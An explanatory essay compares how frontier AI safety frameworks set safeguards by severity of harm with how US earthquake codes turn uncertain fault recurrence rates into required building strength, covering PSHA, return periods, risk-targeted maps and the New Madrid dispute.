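# Setting frontier AI safeguards by severity of harm when probabilities are unknown: a comparison with earthquake codes

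## Two ways to decide how much protection is enough

Earthquake codes set how strong a new building must be. Frontier AI safety frameworks similarly set out how AI companies will manage the risks of their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Both codes and frameworks deal with disasters that are rare or have never happened, so nobody can work out from past cases how much protection is enough. One way to decide is to try to estimate the probability anyway and base the protection on it. The other is to base the protection on how bad the disaster would be, regardless of its probability.

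The Seattle Fault, a shallow fault zone, runs beneath the Seattle area. Its last known great earthquake came in 923 or 924 CE, long before anyone there kept written records. An engineer can describe in some detail what a repeat would do to a Seattle hospital and the people in it, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a repeat is during the hospital's lifetime. *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts the chance of a magnitude 6.5 or larger earthquake on the fault at 5% in 50 years. But soil, water, forest and city hide many of the region's shallow faults, and the agency warns that its rates for the mapped ones may be too low for the region as a whole.

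The harm from an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon is also easy enough to describe, but there is no equivalent of a fault that can be dug up and dated to estimate its probability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The same month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. These cases show that the worry is not purely hypothetical, but they do not provide a yearly rate of attacks.

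### Models, safeguards and thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use a government definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so the frontier moves as AI advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines them by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends it at most as a first filter in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation.

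A safeguard level is the set of access limits, misuse filters, protections against theft, and monitoring that a developer requires for a given model. A developer can release the same model at two levels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November successors to the pair above, which again share one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security work have to apply for Mythos.

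A capability threshold usually determines when a model moves from one level to another. It describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once the model has it or the developer cannot show that the model lacks it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes one case from that year, in which the company decided to treat the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and therefore activated the matching safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the upper of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. Under this kind of rule, uncertainty about what a model can do leads to stronger safeguards, whereas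 a risk estimate has no such default because someone has to supply a number.

### Return periods

In earthquake engineering, the recurrence rate is the average number of earthquakes of a given size per year on a fault or in a region. For magnitude 6.5 and above on the Seattle Fault, it is about one in 1,000 per year. The return period sounds similar but describes the shaking at a particular site. It is one divided by the yearly rate at which shaking there exceeds a given level. A nearby moderate earthquake and a distant huge one can shake a hospital equally hard, so the return period there depends on all the faults around it. Engineers add up the contributions of these faults in a calculation called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA).

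Codes and maps rarely state a return period outright. They give the chance that shaking will exceed some level within 50 years, which is roughly the life of a building. To convert, start from the expected number of exceedances. If the return period is T years, then over t years one expects t/T of them. Suppose that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. *Earthquake Hazards 101* gives the next step: the chance of seeing none is e raised to minus the expected number. The chance P of seeing at least one is whatever remains:

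P = 1 − exp(−t/T), and so T = −t / ln(1 − P)

For a 10% chance in 50 years, T is 50 divided by 0.10536, or about 475 years. For a 2% chance in 50 years, T is 50 divided by 0.0202, or about 2,475 years. Both pairs are common in earthquake engineering, and USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* lists them. Using the fault's average interval of 1,000 years as T in the same formula gives the 5% for Seattle.

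A return period is the average time between events, so an event can come sooner or later than that. *Different Probability Maps* gives the example of someone who lives on a 100-year floodplain for 50 years and has a 39% chance of seeing such a flood. Shaking with a 475-year return period has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 475 years, and a 10% chance in the first 50.

The formula also assumes that an earthquake on a fault is as likely the day after the last one as five centuries later. USGS thinks this is probably wrong for a single fault, where strain builds up between ruptures. It still uses the assumption when the dates of past earthquakes are uncertain or when many faults contribute to the hazard, because the assumption is simple and gives reasonable answers.

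### Kinds of not knowing

Some of the uncertainty about earthquakes comes from chance. Deep earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more struck the Puget Sound region around Seattle in 1949, 1965 and 2001. The gaps were 16 and 36 years, an average of 26. With that average, the formula gives an 85% chance of another in 50 years. Even if the average were exactly right, nobody could say whether the next gap will be 10 years or 60. Engineers call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and studying the average further would not reduce it.

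But the 26 is an average of only two gaps, so it is uncertain for lack of knowledge. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and a longer record would reduce it. Another example is the Cascadia Subduction Zone, the plate boundary off the Pacific Northwest coast. USGS puts the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake there in the next 50 years at 10% with the no-memory formula and 15% with a model that accounts for the last one having struck in 1700. The two estimates are for the same fault and differ only because of the model used.

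The difference matters in practice when many buildings rely on the same estimate of how often a fault produces earthquakes. Luck varies from town to town, so some will have fewer earthquakes than expected in a century even if others have more. But an error in the recurrence rate affects every building near that fault at once, for as long as nobody notices it.

Having a wide range of estimates is very different from having no basis for an estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) encountered both problems in trying to turn the companies' thresholds into numbers. For cybercrime, it started from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Despite this tenfold range, the estimate still supported a decision about public access to the most advanced systems, which added about $68 billion of harm a year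 in the model. Every dollar figure in the model scales with the starting number, so the bottom of the interval gives about $14 billion, still far above the $1 billion reference line. For access restricted to vetted customers, whether the added harm exceeded that line depended on where in the interval the true damage lay. The $68 billion figure itself is not reliable, because the share of harm that AI adds is the researchers' illustrative guess and the model doesn't count how AI helps defenders.

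For biological weapons, they set up the same kind of equation but assigned no values to the number of attempts per year or the casualties per success, because the evidence was "too thin to support a quantitative floor". Researchers have tests for whether a model can explain a protocol, but no agreed tests for how much AI helps with stabilising an agent or spreading it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. Anyone could write down a range, say from one in a thousand to one in a million per year, but nothing would rule out extending it to one in 100 million.

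By contrast, there is a basis for estimating how often large earthquakes occur on the shallow faults around Puget Sound. Geological traces of past ruptures, taken together, suggest an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more about every 265 years. A separate estimate, extrapolated from 20 smaller earthquakes recorded since 1960, is about every 280 years. Unmapped faults are a good reason to suspect that both estimates are off, but the two rest on different kinds of evidence and roughly agree.

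### Weighting, scenarios and sorting

Three devices for setting protection are easy to confuse, partly because engineers and AI companies use the word "risk" for all of them.

A probability-weighted rule multiplies harms by their estimated probabilities. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. In an invented example, 20 attempts a year with a 1% success rate and $1 billion of harm per success give an expected harm of $200 million a year. If the true success rate is 0.01%, expected harm falls to $2 million a year, and the amount worth spending on protection falls too. A risk threshold is a similar rule that limits estimated risk by stating a probability together with an amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued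 safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can use such a figure in aviation because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they have data and understand how aircraft fail. Developers of frontier AI have little comparable data and understand little about how their systems fail.

Designing for a scenario, which engineers call the deterministic method, means choosing one event and making sure the structure can withstand it. A scenario earthquake is a large event on a known fault, such as a repeat of the one in 923–924, used without regard to how often it happens. USGS's *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps* distinguishes maps of the shaking from one simulated earthquake, which planners use for exercises and drills, from the probabilistic map, which covers all possible earthquakes. Some AI frameworks similarly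 name an intolerable outcome, write threat scenarios that lead to it, and test whether the model could uniquely enable one. Probability isn't part of the calculation at this stage, though it had some influence on which events were chosen as scenarios.

Sorting by the harm a failure would cause does not require specifying an event. US codes assign every building a risk category on this basis, so a hospital ranks above a warehouse wherever the two stand. Using a scenario would not separate a hospital from a warehouse next door, because both face the same earthquake. A rule is a consequence trigger if it sets protection directly from such a category, without an estimate of how likely the harm is.

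Capability thresholds mostly set protection by severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as a way to sort risks into levels by potential impact. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 0% on a criterion that asks for risk tolerance to be stated as severity times probability, because the definition was vague and included no probabilities. The criticism of vagueness is fair, but the lack of probabilities is a defect only if OpenAI should have used a probability-weighted rule.

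### How real systems combine them

Hardly anyone uses one device alone. In US practice, all three can help determine a building's Seismic Design Category, a letter from A to F based on the shaking expected at the site and the building's use. The strictest category, F, applies to hospitals, fire stations and other essential buildings on sites where very severe shaking is expected, typically within a few kilometres of a major fault. The expected shaking comes from probabilistic maps, and in some places limits taken from scenario earthquakes cap the mapped values, as the National Institute of Building Sciences' *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes.

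AI frameworks mix the two approaches less openly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reserves "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented new ones, and neither definition contains a figure for likelihood. Google DeepMind's biological capability threshold instead depends on whether the model's help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability, but the threshold gives no figure for it.

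Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches deliberately. Companies would define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They argue that risk thresholds are better founded but that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. They also worry that a company facing a numerical limit has a motive to produce a low estimate. Yet without a risk threshold, it is hard to tell whether a capability threshold keeps risk acceptable or was set arbitrarily.

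Applying lessons from building codes to AI therefore requires deciding when the severity of possible harm is a better basis for safeguards than estimated risk. Ignoring probability can lead to heavy restrictions on a model that would never have hurt anyone, but waiting for a good estimate before restricting models can allow the release of a harmful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench ineffective measures and delay may leave society exposed.

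Failures of earthquake protection show that a sensible rule for choosing the level of protection does not guarantee the protection. In 1971 the San Fernando earthquake in California damaged numerous modern buildings that conformed to the code. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, engineers responded with ATC 3-06, a design framework that set the design shaking at a level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and current US provisions descend from it. Buildings can fail because the ground shakes harder than the code requires them to withstand or because they were built weaker than their drawings specified.

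## How a seismic code turns an uncertain rate into a required strength

An engineer designing an ordinary building in the United States makes it strong enough for a level of shaking that the code sets for the site, and doesn't have to judge how often the local faults rupture. That level comes from two calculations. The first, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), uses seismologists' beliefs about the faults to estimate a yearly rate for every level of shaking at the site. The second combines those rates with the chance that a building collapses at each level to find the design shaking that keeps the risk of collapse acceptably low.

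### From faults to a hazard curve

Until the late 1960s, seismologists often gave engineers just one or two figures for a site, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, objected that such figures were ill-defined and did not show how quickly the risk would fall as a building was made stronger. He proposed a curve showing how often shaking at the site exceeds each level. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, divides the modern version of the method into five steps.

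The analyst first lists the sources of earthquakes near the site. Most are known faults. Where nobody can identify the faults, the source is an area in which an earthquake could start anywhere.

Each source then needs a recurrence model, which gives the rate of earthquakes of each size. The usual choice is the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the source is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are a tenth as common as those of magnitude 6 or more. The Gutenberg-Richter law lets seismologists estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the many small ones, as they did for the shallow faults around Puget Sound. In the main alternative, the characteristic earthquake model, a fault tends to repeat a large earthquake of roughly the same size, and does so more often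 than seismologists would predict from its small earthquakes. Two analysts with the same record of small earthquakes can therefore disagree about how often damaging ones occur.

The third step is to work out how far from the site earthquakes are likely to occur. Analysts usually assume that an earthquake is equally likely anywhere along a fault.

A ground-motion model then predicts the shaking at the site from the magnitude, the distance and local conditions such as soil. The prediction has to be a range because shaking can vary widely at similar distances from the same earthquake. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Baker illustrates the calculation with an old, simple model. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away, it gives a median peak acceleration of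 0.38 g and a 4.3% chance of more than 1 g. That chance is 16% at 3 km and 0.08% at 30 km.

The last step adds everything up:

λ(A > a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(A > a | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dr dm

The left side is the yearly rate at which shaking A exceeds the level a. On the right, νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes above some minimum size on source i, and fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) describe how likely each magnitude and distance is. P(A > a | m, r) comes from the ground-motion model. The integral runs over all magnitudes and distances, and the sum over all sources.

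Suppose a fault 10 km from a site produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake every 200 years on average, and another fault, 30 km away, produces one every 50 years. Using Baker's probabilities, the near fault contributes 0.005 × 0.043 = 0.000215 exceedances of 1 g per year, and the far fault contributes 0.02 × 0.0008 = 0.000016. The total is 0.000231 per year, a return period of about 4,300 years. The near fault accounts for 93% of this total, even though it ruptures less often. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives the hazard curve.

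Cornell's 1968 version had no scatter, so a given magnitude and distance always produced the same shaking. In the two-fault example, the rate of shaking above 1 g would then be zero, because the near fault would never produce more than 0.38 g. Baker sees little hope of reducing the scatter much, because magnitude and distance describe a rupture and the rock its waves pass through very crudely.

Cornell's worked example also shows how much the result can depend on judgement. It uses an invented site with two faults to the northwest. The closer fault had no recorded earthquakes, but Cornell gave it the same activity per kilometre as the farther one because the two were geologically similar. In his table of contributions, the closer fault accounted for about 40% of the rate of strong acceleration at the site. A reader who disagreed with his assumption could find it in the table, change it and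 redo the sum. Cornell considered this openness to review one of the method's advantages.

### Averaging over rival models

Seismologists often can't tell which recurrence or ground-motion model is right, so PSHA uses a logic tree. Each branch is a complete set of models and parameters with its own hazard curve. Analysts weight each branch by how strongly they believe it is the best description, then usually multiply each branch's rate by its weight and add the results.

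Averaging rates gives pessimistic branches a lot of influence. For example, one model of a fault might put large earthquakes every 500 years and another every 5,000. If analysts think the first model is probably wrong and give it a weight of 10%, the average rate is 0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.00038 per year, or about one earthquake every 2,600 years. More than half of that rate comes from the first model. Averaging the intervals instead would give 4,550 years, which would understate the expected number of earthquakes.

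A logic tree is therefore somewhat cautious even without an added safety margin. But this caution depends on the tree including the pessimistic model, because any possibility left out has a weight of zero.

### From shaking to collapse

Two buildings designed for the same shaking can differ in materials and workmanship, and two earthquakes with the same peak shaking can strain a building differently. Engineers describe the resulting uncertainty with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of collapse at each level of shaking. A hazard curve alone would be enough to calculate the risk of collapse if every building collapsed exactly when the shaking passed the mapped level. A building designed for shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years would then have a 2% chance of collapse in 50 years.

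Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, combined the two curves as follows:

yearly collapse rate = ∫ H(a) f(a) da

H(a) is the hazard curve, and f(a) is the probability density of the building's collapse strength, meaning the level of shaking at which it collapses. For every possible collapse strength, the calculation weights the rate at which shaking exceeds it by how likely the building is to have that strength. The calculation assumes a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking, based partly on computer analyses of model buildings designed to the code. It uses 0.8 for the spread of the fragility curve, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of collapse strength.

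Earlier US design maps gave similar levels of design shaking for a site in the San Francisco Bay Area (1.38 g) and one in Memphis, Tennessee (1.29 g). Each level had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Yet a building's calculated risk of collapse over 50 years was 1.1% at the Bay Area site and 0.7% in Memphis. The risks differed because buildings can collapse in shaking weaker or stronger than the mapped level, and the two sites had different rates of such shaking. Across the country, collapse risks differed by almost a factor of four.

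Luco and colleagues then reversed the calculation. They fixed the risk of collapse at 1% in 50 years and adjusted the shaking specified for each site to meet it. This raised the value for San Francisco to 1.44 g and lowered it to 1.04 g for Memphis. US codes have since adopted the method, and the resulting level of shaking is called the risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake (MCER). Engineers design for two-thirds of the MCER, because experience suggested that code-compliant buildings can take at least 1.5 times the shaking they are designed for without collapsing. Near some major faults, a cap based on scenario earthquakes replaces the calculated value, which leaves a higher risk there.

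Luco and colleagues chose the 1% because it was roughly the average risk that existing maps already produced in the western United States. They did not derive it from a study of how much risk people should accept. The calculation makes risk more even between places, but the overall level comes largely from earlier practice.

The generic fragility curve is another weak point. Changing its spread to 0.6 or 1.0 made little difference to the maps overall, but the curve can be wrong for a particular kind of earthquake. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that the method may give too little protection where the tectonic setting differs greatly from the one used to develop the curve.

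### When the recurrence rate is three times too low

Because the calculation is explicit, it is possible to follow an error in the recurrence rate all the way to the required strength. Take a simple hazard curve:

H(a) = H₀ (a/a₀)⁻ᵏ

Here a₀ is the shaking with a 2,475-year return period, so H₀ is 1/2,475 per year. The exponent k describes how quickly shaking becomes rarer as it gets stronger. With k = 2, shaking twice as strong is four times as rare. Cornell's example had this form, with k = 2 for peak acceleration.

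Suppose that the building has a 10% chance of collapse at a₀ and a fragility spread β of 0.6. If collapse strength follows a lognormal distribution, its median is a₀ × exp(1.28β), or about 2.2 times a₀. The integral then has an exact solution:

yearly collapse rate = H₀ × exp(−1.28kβ + k²β²/2)

For k = 2, the exponential is 0.44, so the collapse rate is 0.44/2,475, or about 0.00018 per year. Over 50 years, the risk of collapse is 0.9%.

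Suppose that earthquakes of every size are three times as frequent as seismologists thought. The rate at every point on the hazard curve triples, and so does the yearly collapse rate. To restore the intended risk, the engineer has to multiply the building's strength by some factor s. If the fragility curve keeps its shape and shifts to higher shaking, this divides the collapse rate by sᵏ, so sᵏ must equal 3, which gives s = 3^(1/k).

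| k | Intended 50-year collapse risk | Risk if the true rate is three times higher | Strength needed to restore the intended risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3.00 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.73 times |
| 3 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.44 times |

When k is above 1, doubling a building's strength more than halves the rate of shaking that exceeds it, so an error in the rate changes the required strength by a smaller factor. At k = 1 the two factors are equal. Below 1 the strength must change by a larger factor than the error in the rate, which matters for hazards with very heavy tails.

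The exponent also depends on the kind of building, because acceleration matters most for short, stiff buildings and displacement for tall, flexible ones. In Cornell's example it was 2 for peak acceleration, 1.6 for velocity and 1.33 for displacement. Correcting a threefold underestimate of the rate would then mean multiplying the design value by 1.7, 2.0 or 2.3 respectively, so a tower would need a larger proportional increase than a two-storey house.

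Real hazard curves bend, so no single k describes a site, but the Memphis figures from Luco and colleagues give a rough local slope. Lowering the design shaking there by 19% raised the collapse risk from 0.7% to 1.0%, which corresponds to a k of about 1.7. With that slope, if the true rate were three times the estimate, a building would need to be roughly twice as strong to keep the same risk.

The error shrinks further if it affects only one of several sources. Suppose a fault supplies half the estimated hazard at a site, and its estimated rate is a third of the true rate. The correct total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5, or twice the estimate, and with k = 2 the building needs to be only 1.41 times as strong.

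None of this helps people while the error goes unnoticed. Their building meets the map's strength requirement, but if the error affects every source, its yearly risk of collapse is three times what the code intended, whatever the value of k. A steep hazard curve only makes the error easier to correct. It reduces the error's effect on required strength in the final step, when the code converts risk into strength, and that step requires knowing how much each increase in strength reduces the risk.

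### How well seismologists know the rates

A threefold error is not extreme. Large earthquakes on a given fault are often centuries apart, and seismometers have existed only since the 1880s. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) describes a simulation of 10,000 earthquake histories, each half as long as the average gap between earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. About 46% of the histories contained no such earthquake, so a seismologist relying on one of them might conclude that the fault could not produce one. The true rate was half an earthquake per history, so the remaining histories, with at least one each, made large earthquakes look at least twice as frequent as they were.

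Geologists can extend the record by digging across a fault and dating the layers that past earthquakes disturbed. Pallett Creek, on the San Andreas Fault in southern California, has one of the longest such records. Its nine gaps between earthquakes average 132 years, with a standard deviation of 105 years. In 1989 the geologists who worked on the record estimated the chance that the large 1857 earthquake would repeat before 2019. Their estimates ranged from 7% to 51%, although the San Andreas is one of the best-studied faults in the world.

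A shorter and more regular record can mislead in another way. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield, also on the San Andreas Fault, roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. USGS predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004.

### The dispute over New Madrid

The best-known American dispute over how often large earthquakes recur is about the New Madrid seismic zone, in the middle of the continent near Memphis. Several large earthquakes struck there in the winter of 1811–1812. No instruments recorded them, so their magnitudes have been estimated from written accounts. The estimates range from about 7 to 8, and recent work favours the lower end.

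Evidence of earlier earthquakes comes from buried sand. Strong shaking can turn wet sand underground into a liquid, which bursts through the soil above and spreads over the surface. Sediment later covers the sand, and geologists can date the deposit from the material around it. Deposits in the New Madrid region suggest that earlier series of large earthquakes occurred around 900 and 1450 CE, which implies an average interval of about 500 years.

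GPS measurements suggest a much longer interval between large earthquakes. In 2009 Eric Calais and Seth Stein estimated motion across the zone at less than 0.2 mm per year. A magnitude 7 earthquake typically moves a fault by a metre or two. At 0.2 mm per year, that much movement takes 5,000 to 10,000 years to accumulate, which is 10 to 20 times the interval estimated from the sand.

Both sets of evidence could be accurate if the fault's behaviour has changed. Stein and colleagues argue that faults inside continents can produce a few large earthquakes and then become inactive for a long time. In North China, large earthquakes have moved from one fault system to another, and no segment has ruptured twice in 2,000 years. If the New Madrid faults behave the same way, the series of earthquakes that left the sand may be over.

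Arthur Frankel, a USGS seismologist who led work on the national hazard maps, read the GPS evidence differently. In 2012 he and two colleagues reported that stations on opposite sides of one of the main faults were moving relative to each other by about 0.37 mm per year. They found this consistent with slip at depth that could produce a magnitude 7.3 earthquake every 500 years, if stress had already built up on the shallow part of the fault. Whichever reading of the strain is right, the sand shows that large earthquakes have come in several series in recent geological time. Mapmakers therefore can't assign them a rate near zero just because the ground is moving slowly now.

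The practical dispute is whether Memphis should build as if it were in California. The 1982 USGS map put the hazard at New Madrid at about a third of that along the San Andreas Fault, and the 1996 map put it above the San Andreas hazard. Stein and colleagues attribute most of the change to a new definition of hazard. The old map showed shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years, and the new one used a 2% chance, or about once in 2,475 years. If large earthquakes come every 500 years, there might be none in 475 years, but there would be about five in 2,475 years. California has far more earthquakes over the same period, but this does not make the strongest shaking at a Californian site five or ten times as strong.

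Frankel defended the comparison along these lines. Stein and colleagues reply that California deforms 50 times faster than New Madrid and is 30 to 100 times more seismically active, so treating the two as comparable probably greatly overstates the hazard at New Madrid. Those ratios show that earthquakes are much more common in California, but they don't show how strong the 2,475-year shaking in Memphis is. Their stronger argument is about whether it is worth designing ordinary buildings, which last 50 to 100 years, for such rare shaking. That is a question about how to spend money, and a better estimate of the recurrence rate would help but would not be enough to answer it.

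Inputs other than the recurrence rate are also uncertain. Stein and colleagues compared maps of the same region made with different assumptions. Raising the assumed largest magnitude from 7 to 8 increased the mapped shaking in St Louis by about 35%, and switching between two published ground-motion models changed it by about 80%. For Memphis in 2000–2050, a recurrence model that accounts for the time since 1811 gave 64% of the shaking from the usual model, which ignores that time. Altogether, the predictions for the two cities varied by more than a factor of three. Maps that assumed a largest magnitude of 7 were similar to maps that assumed the large earthquakes were over and only aftershocks remained. How large the earthquakes were may therefore matter as much for choosing a building's strength as whether they will return.

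The code's required strength at Memphis changed although none of this had been resolved. Using the existing hazard curve, Luco and colleagues calculated that the move to a 1% collapse risk cut the design shaking there by about a fifth.

### Structured disagreement among experts

The same problem arose for nuclear power plants, where the stakes were higher. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out a PSHA of plant sites in the eastern United States for the federal nuclear regulator. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by utilities, carried out its own. Although the two had access to much the same evidence, Livermore's mean hazard curve was far above EPRI's for many sites, while the medians were much closer.

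A single expert's estimate can pull the mean well away from the median. Suppose four experts put the yearly rate of some damaging shaking at one in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 500. The median is one in 10,000, but the mean is nearly five times as high. Likewise, at Livermore, one expert's ground-motion model predicted much stronger shaking than the others and raised the mean. A regulator deciding whether a plant was safe enough could get a different answer depending on which study, or which average, it used.

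The regulator, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve this problem. Its 1997 report attributed much of it to how the studies had consulted experts. The committee proposed a process in which experts work from a shared set of data, challenge each other's models in workshops and evaluate all the credible models, including those they did not propose. A designated person or team then builds a logic tree meant to represent the views of the whole informed technical community, including its range of disagreement. An outlying view gets much weight only if it holds up under questioning. The committee defined four levels of study, from a small team reviewing the literature to a panel of experts meeting over several years, so the effort can match the importance of the site. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake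 challenge ESHM20* (2024) describes SSHAC studies as the nuclear industry's formal procedure for testing and evaluating PSHA models and their components.

The process makes it much less likely that two teams will reach different answers because they averaged opinions differently, but it can't protect against an error that the whole community shares. Before 2011, Japanese seismologists widely believed that magnitude 9 earthquakes would not occur off the Tohoku coast, and a faithful survey of their views would have given that possibility little weight. Experts also tend to state ranges that are too narrow. Stein and colleagues cite research across many fields in which 20% to 45% of actual results fell outside limits that should have contained 98%.

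### Testing the maps against later shaking

A hazard map can in principle be proved wrong, but a single strong earthquake rarely does so. If a map shows the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, about one site in ten should experience stronger shaking in that time. If none did, the map would have overestimated the hazard.

Stein and colleagues think there have been too many surprises to explain in this way. The 2010 version of the Japanese national map gave part of the Tohoku region less than a 0.1% chance of shaking at a certain damaging intensity in 30 years, and shaking of that intensity occurred within two years. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed more than 80,000 people, occurred on a fault where the map showed low hazard because few earthquakes had been recorded there. In Christchurch, New Zealand, an earthquake in February 2011 produced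 much stronger shaking than the map predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that starting from large earthquakes biases the comparison against the maps, because it leaves out the places where little or nothing happened.

In an opinion piece, Stein and two colleagues repeated Geller's argument that Japan should discard its hazard map and the methods behind it, because the country's deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places where the map showed relatively low hazard. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* that this argument confuses where earthquakes happen with how often shaking at a site exceeds a given level. They are right about this, since a list of deadly earthquakes doesn't count the sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level. But the Tohoku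 map also rested on a mistaken belief about which earthquakes were possible, and correct probability calculations could not fix that mistake.

*Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) tested a map under ideal conditions by comparing it with many simulated shaking histories of the same area, all generated from the map's own parameters. On average the histories matched the map, so the calculation itself appears sound. But individual histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes caused much stronger shaking than the map showed. A real map can be checked against only one history, which may be unusual.

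Studies that compare hazard maps with long historical records, rather than with recent disasters, have tended to find the opposite error, that the maps predict too much shaking. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found that recent models for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France all seemed to predict stronger shaking than historical reports describe. Much of the difference came from the equations that convert ground acceleration or velocity into the intensity scale used in damage reports. The apparent excess may therefore be due more to how researchers read old documents than to errors in the hazard models.

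Instrument records avoid the conversion problem but are shorter. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* pooled about fifty years of data from 143 stations. All three models predicted too many exceedances at the shortest return period and were compatible with the data at longer ones. The compatibility at longer return periods is weak evidence because so few exceedances are expected. Even if every station had operated for the full fifty years, a correct model would predict only about three exceedances of the 2,475-year shaking across the network. One earthquake can also shake several stations, so the stations don't provide 143 independent tests.

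The newest American results are mixed. Calderon and Baker (2026) compared recorded shaking with the levels in the current US design standard and found multiple recordings above every level they examined, including MCER. Most of the recordings above MCER came from moderate earthquakes close to active Californian faults, where the cap on design shaking made exceedances more frequent. Some exceedances are expected even if the maps are right, but their concentration suggests that buildings near these faults are the most likely to experience shaking above the design level.

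By contrast, *Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models* (2026) found that the 2023 US hazard model predicts more large earthquakes than have been observed in regions where it produces the characteristic pattern. This tests the recurrence rates more directly and suggests that the choice between the two recurrence models still matters after decades of data. If the predicted rate is too high, new buildings in those regions would be stronger than the 1% target requires.

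USGS keeps revising the inputs. Its *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (2026), published in August, accompanied a revision of the 2023 model. The revision changed how the model represents uncertainty about ground motion and restored earlier weights for some models in the central and eastern states. According to *Evaluating the U.S. Geological Survey's earthquake shaking hazard forecasts* (2026), the updates from 1996 to 2023 together increased the area of the country facing very strong shaking at the 2%-in-50-years level. Buildings designed to the earlier maps still have the strength those maps required.

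## How codes use scenarios and consequence classes

Near the most active faults in California, codes use a scenario earthquake to cap the design shaking calculated from hazard and fragility. The cap was a compromise between engineers in different parts of the country, who have argued about it ever since. Codes also require hospitals, schools and some other buildings to be stronger than ordinary buildings in the same place.

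### How California got a different rule

Until 1997, US codes used a single level of shaking with a 475-year return period. This suited California, where large earthquakes are so frequent that 475-year shaking is unusually strong even for the local faults. It worked much less well for Memphis and Charleston, South Carolina, because large earthquakes there come roughly 500 years apart, so 475-year shaking could be far weaker than the shaking from another large earthquake.

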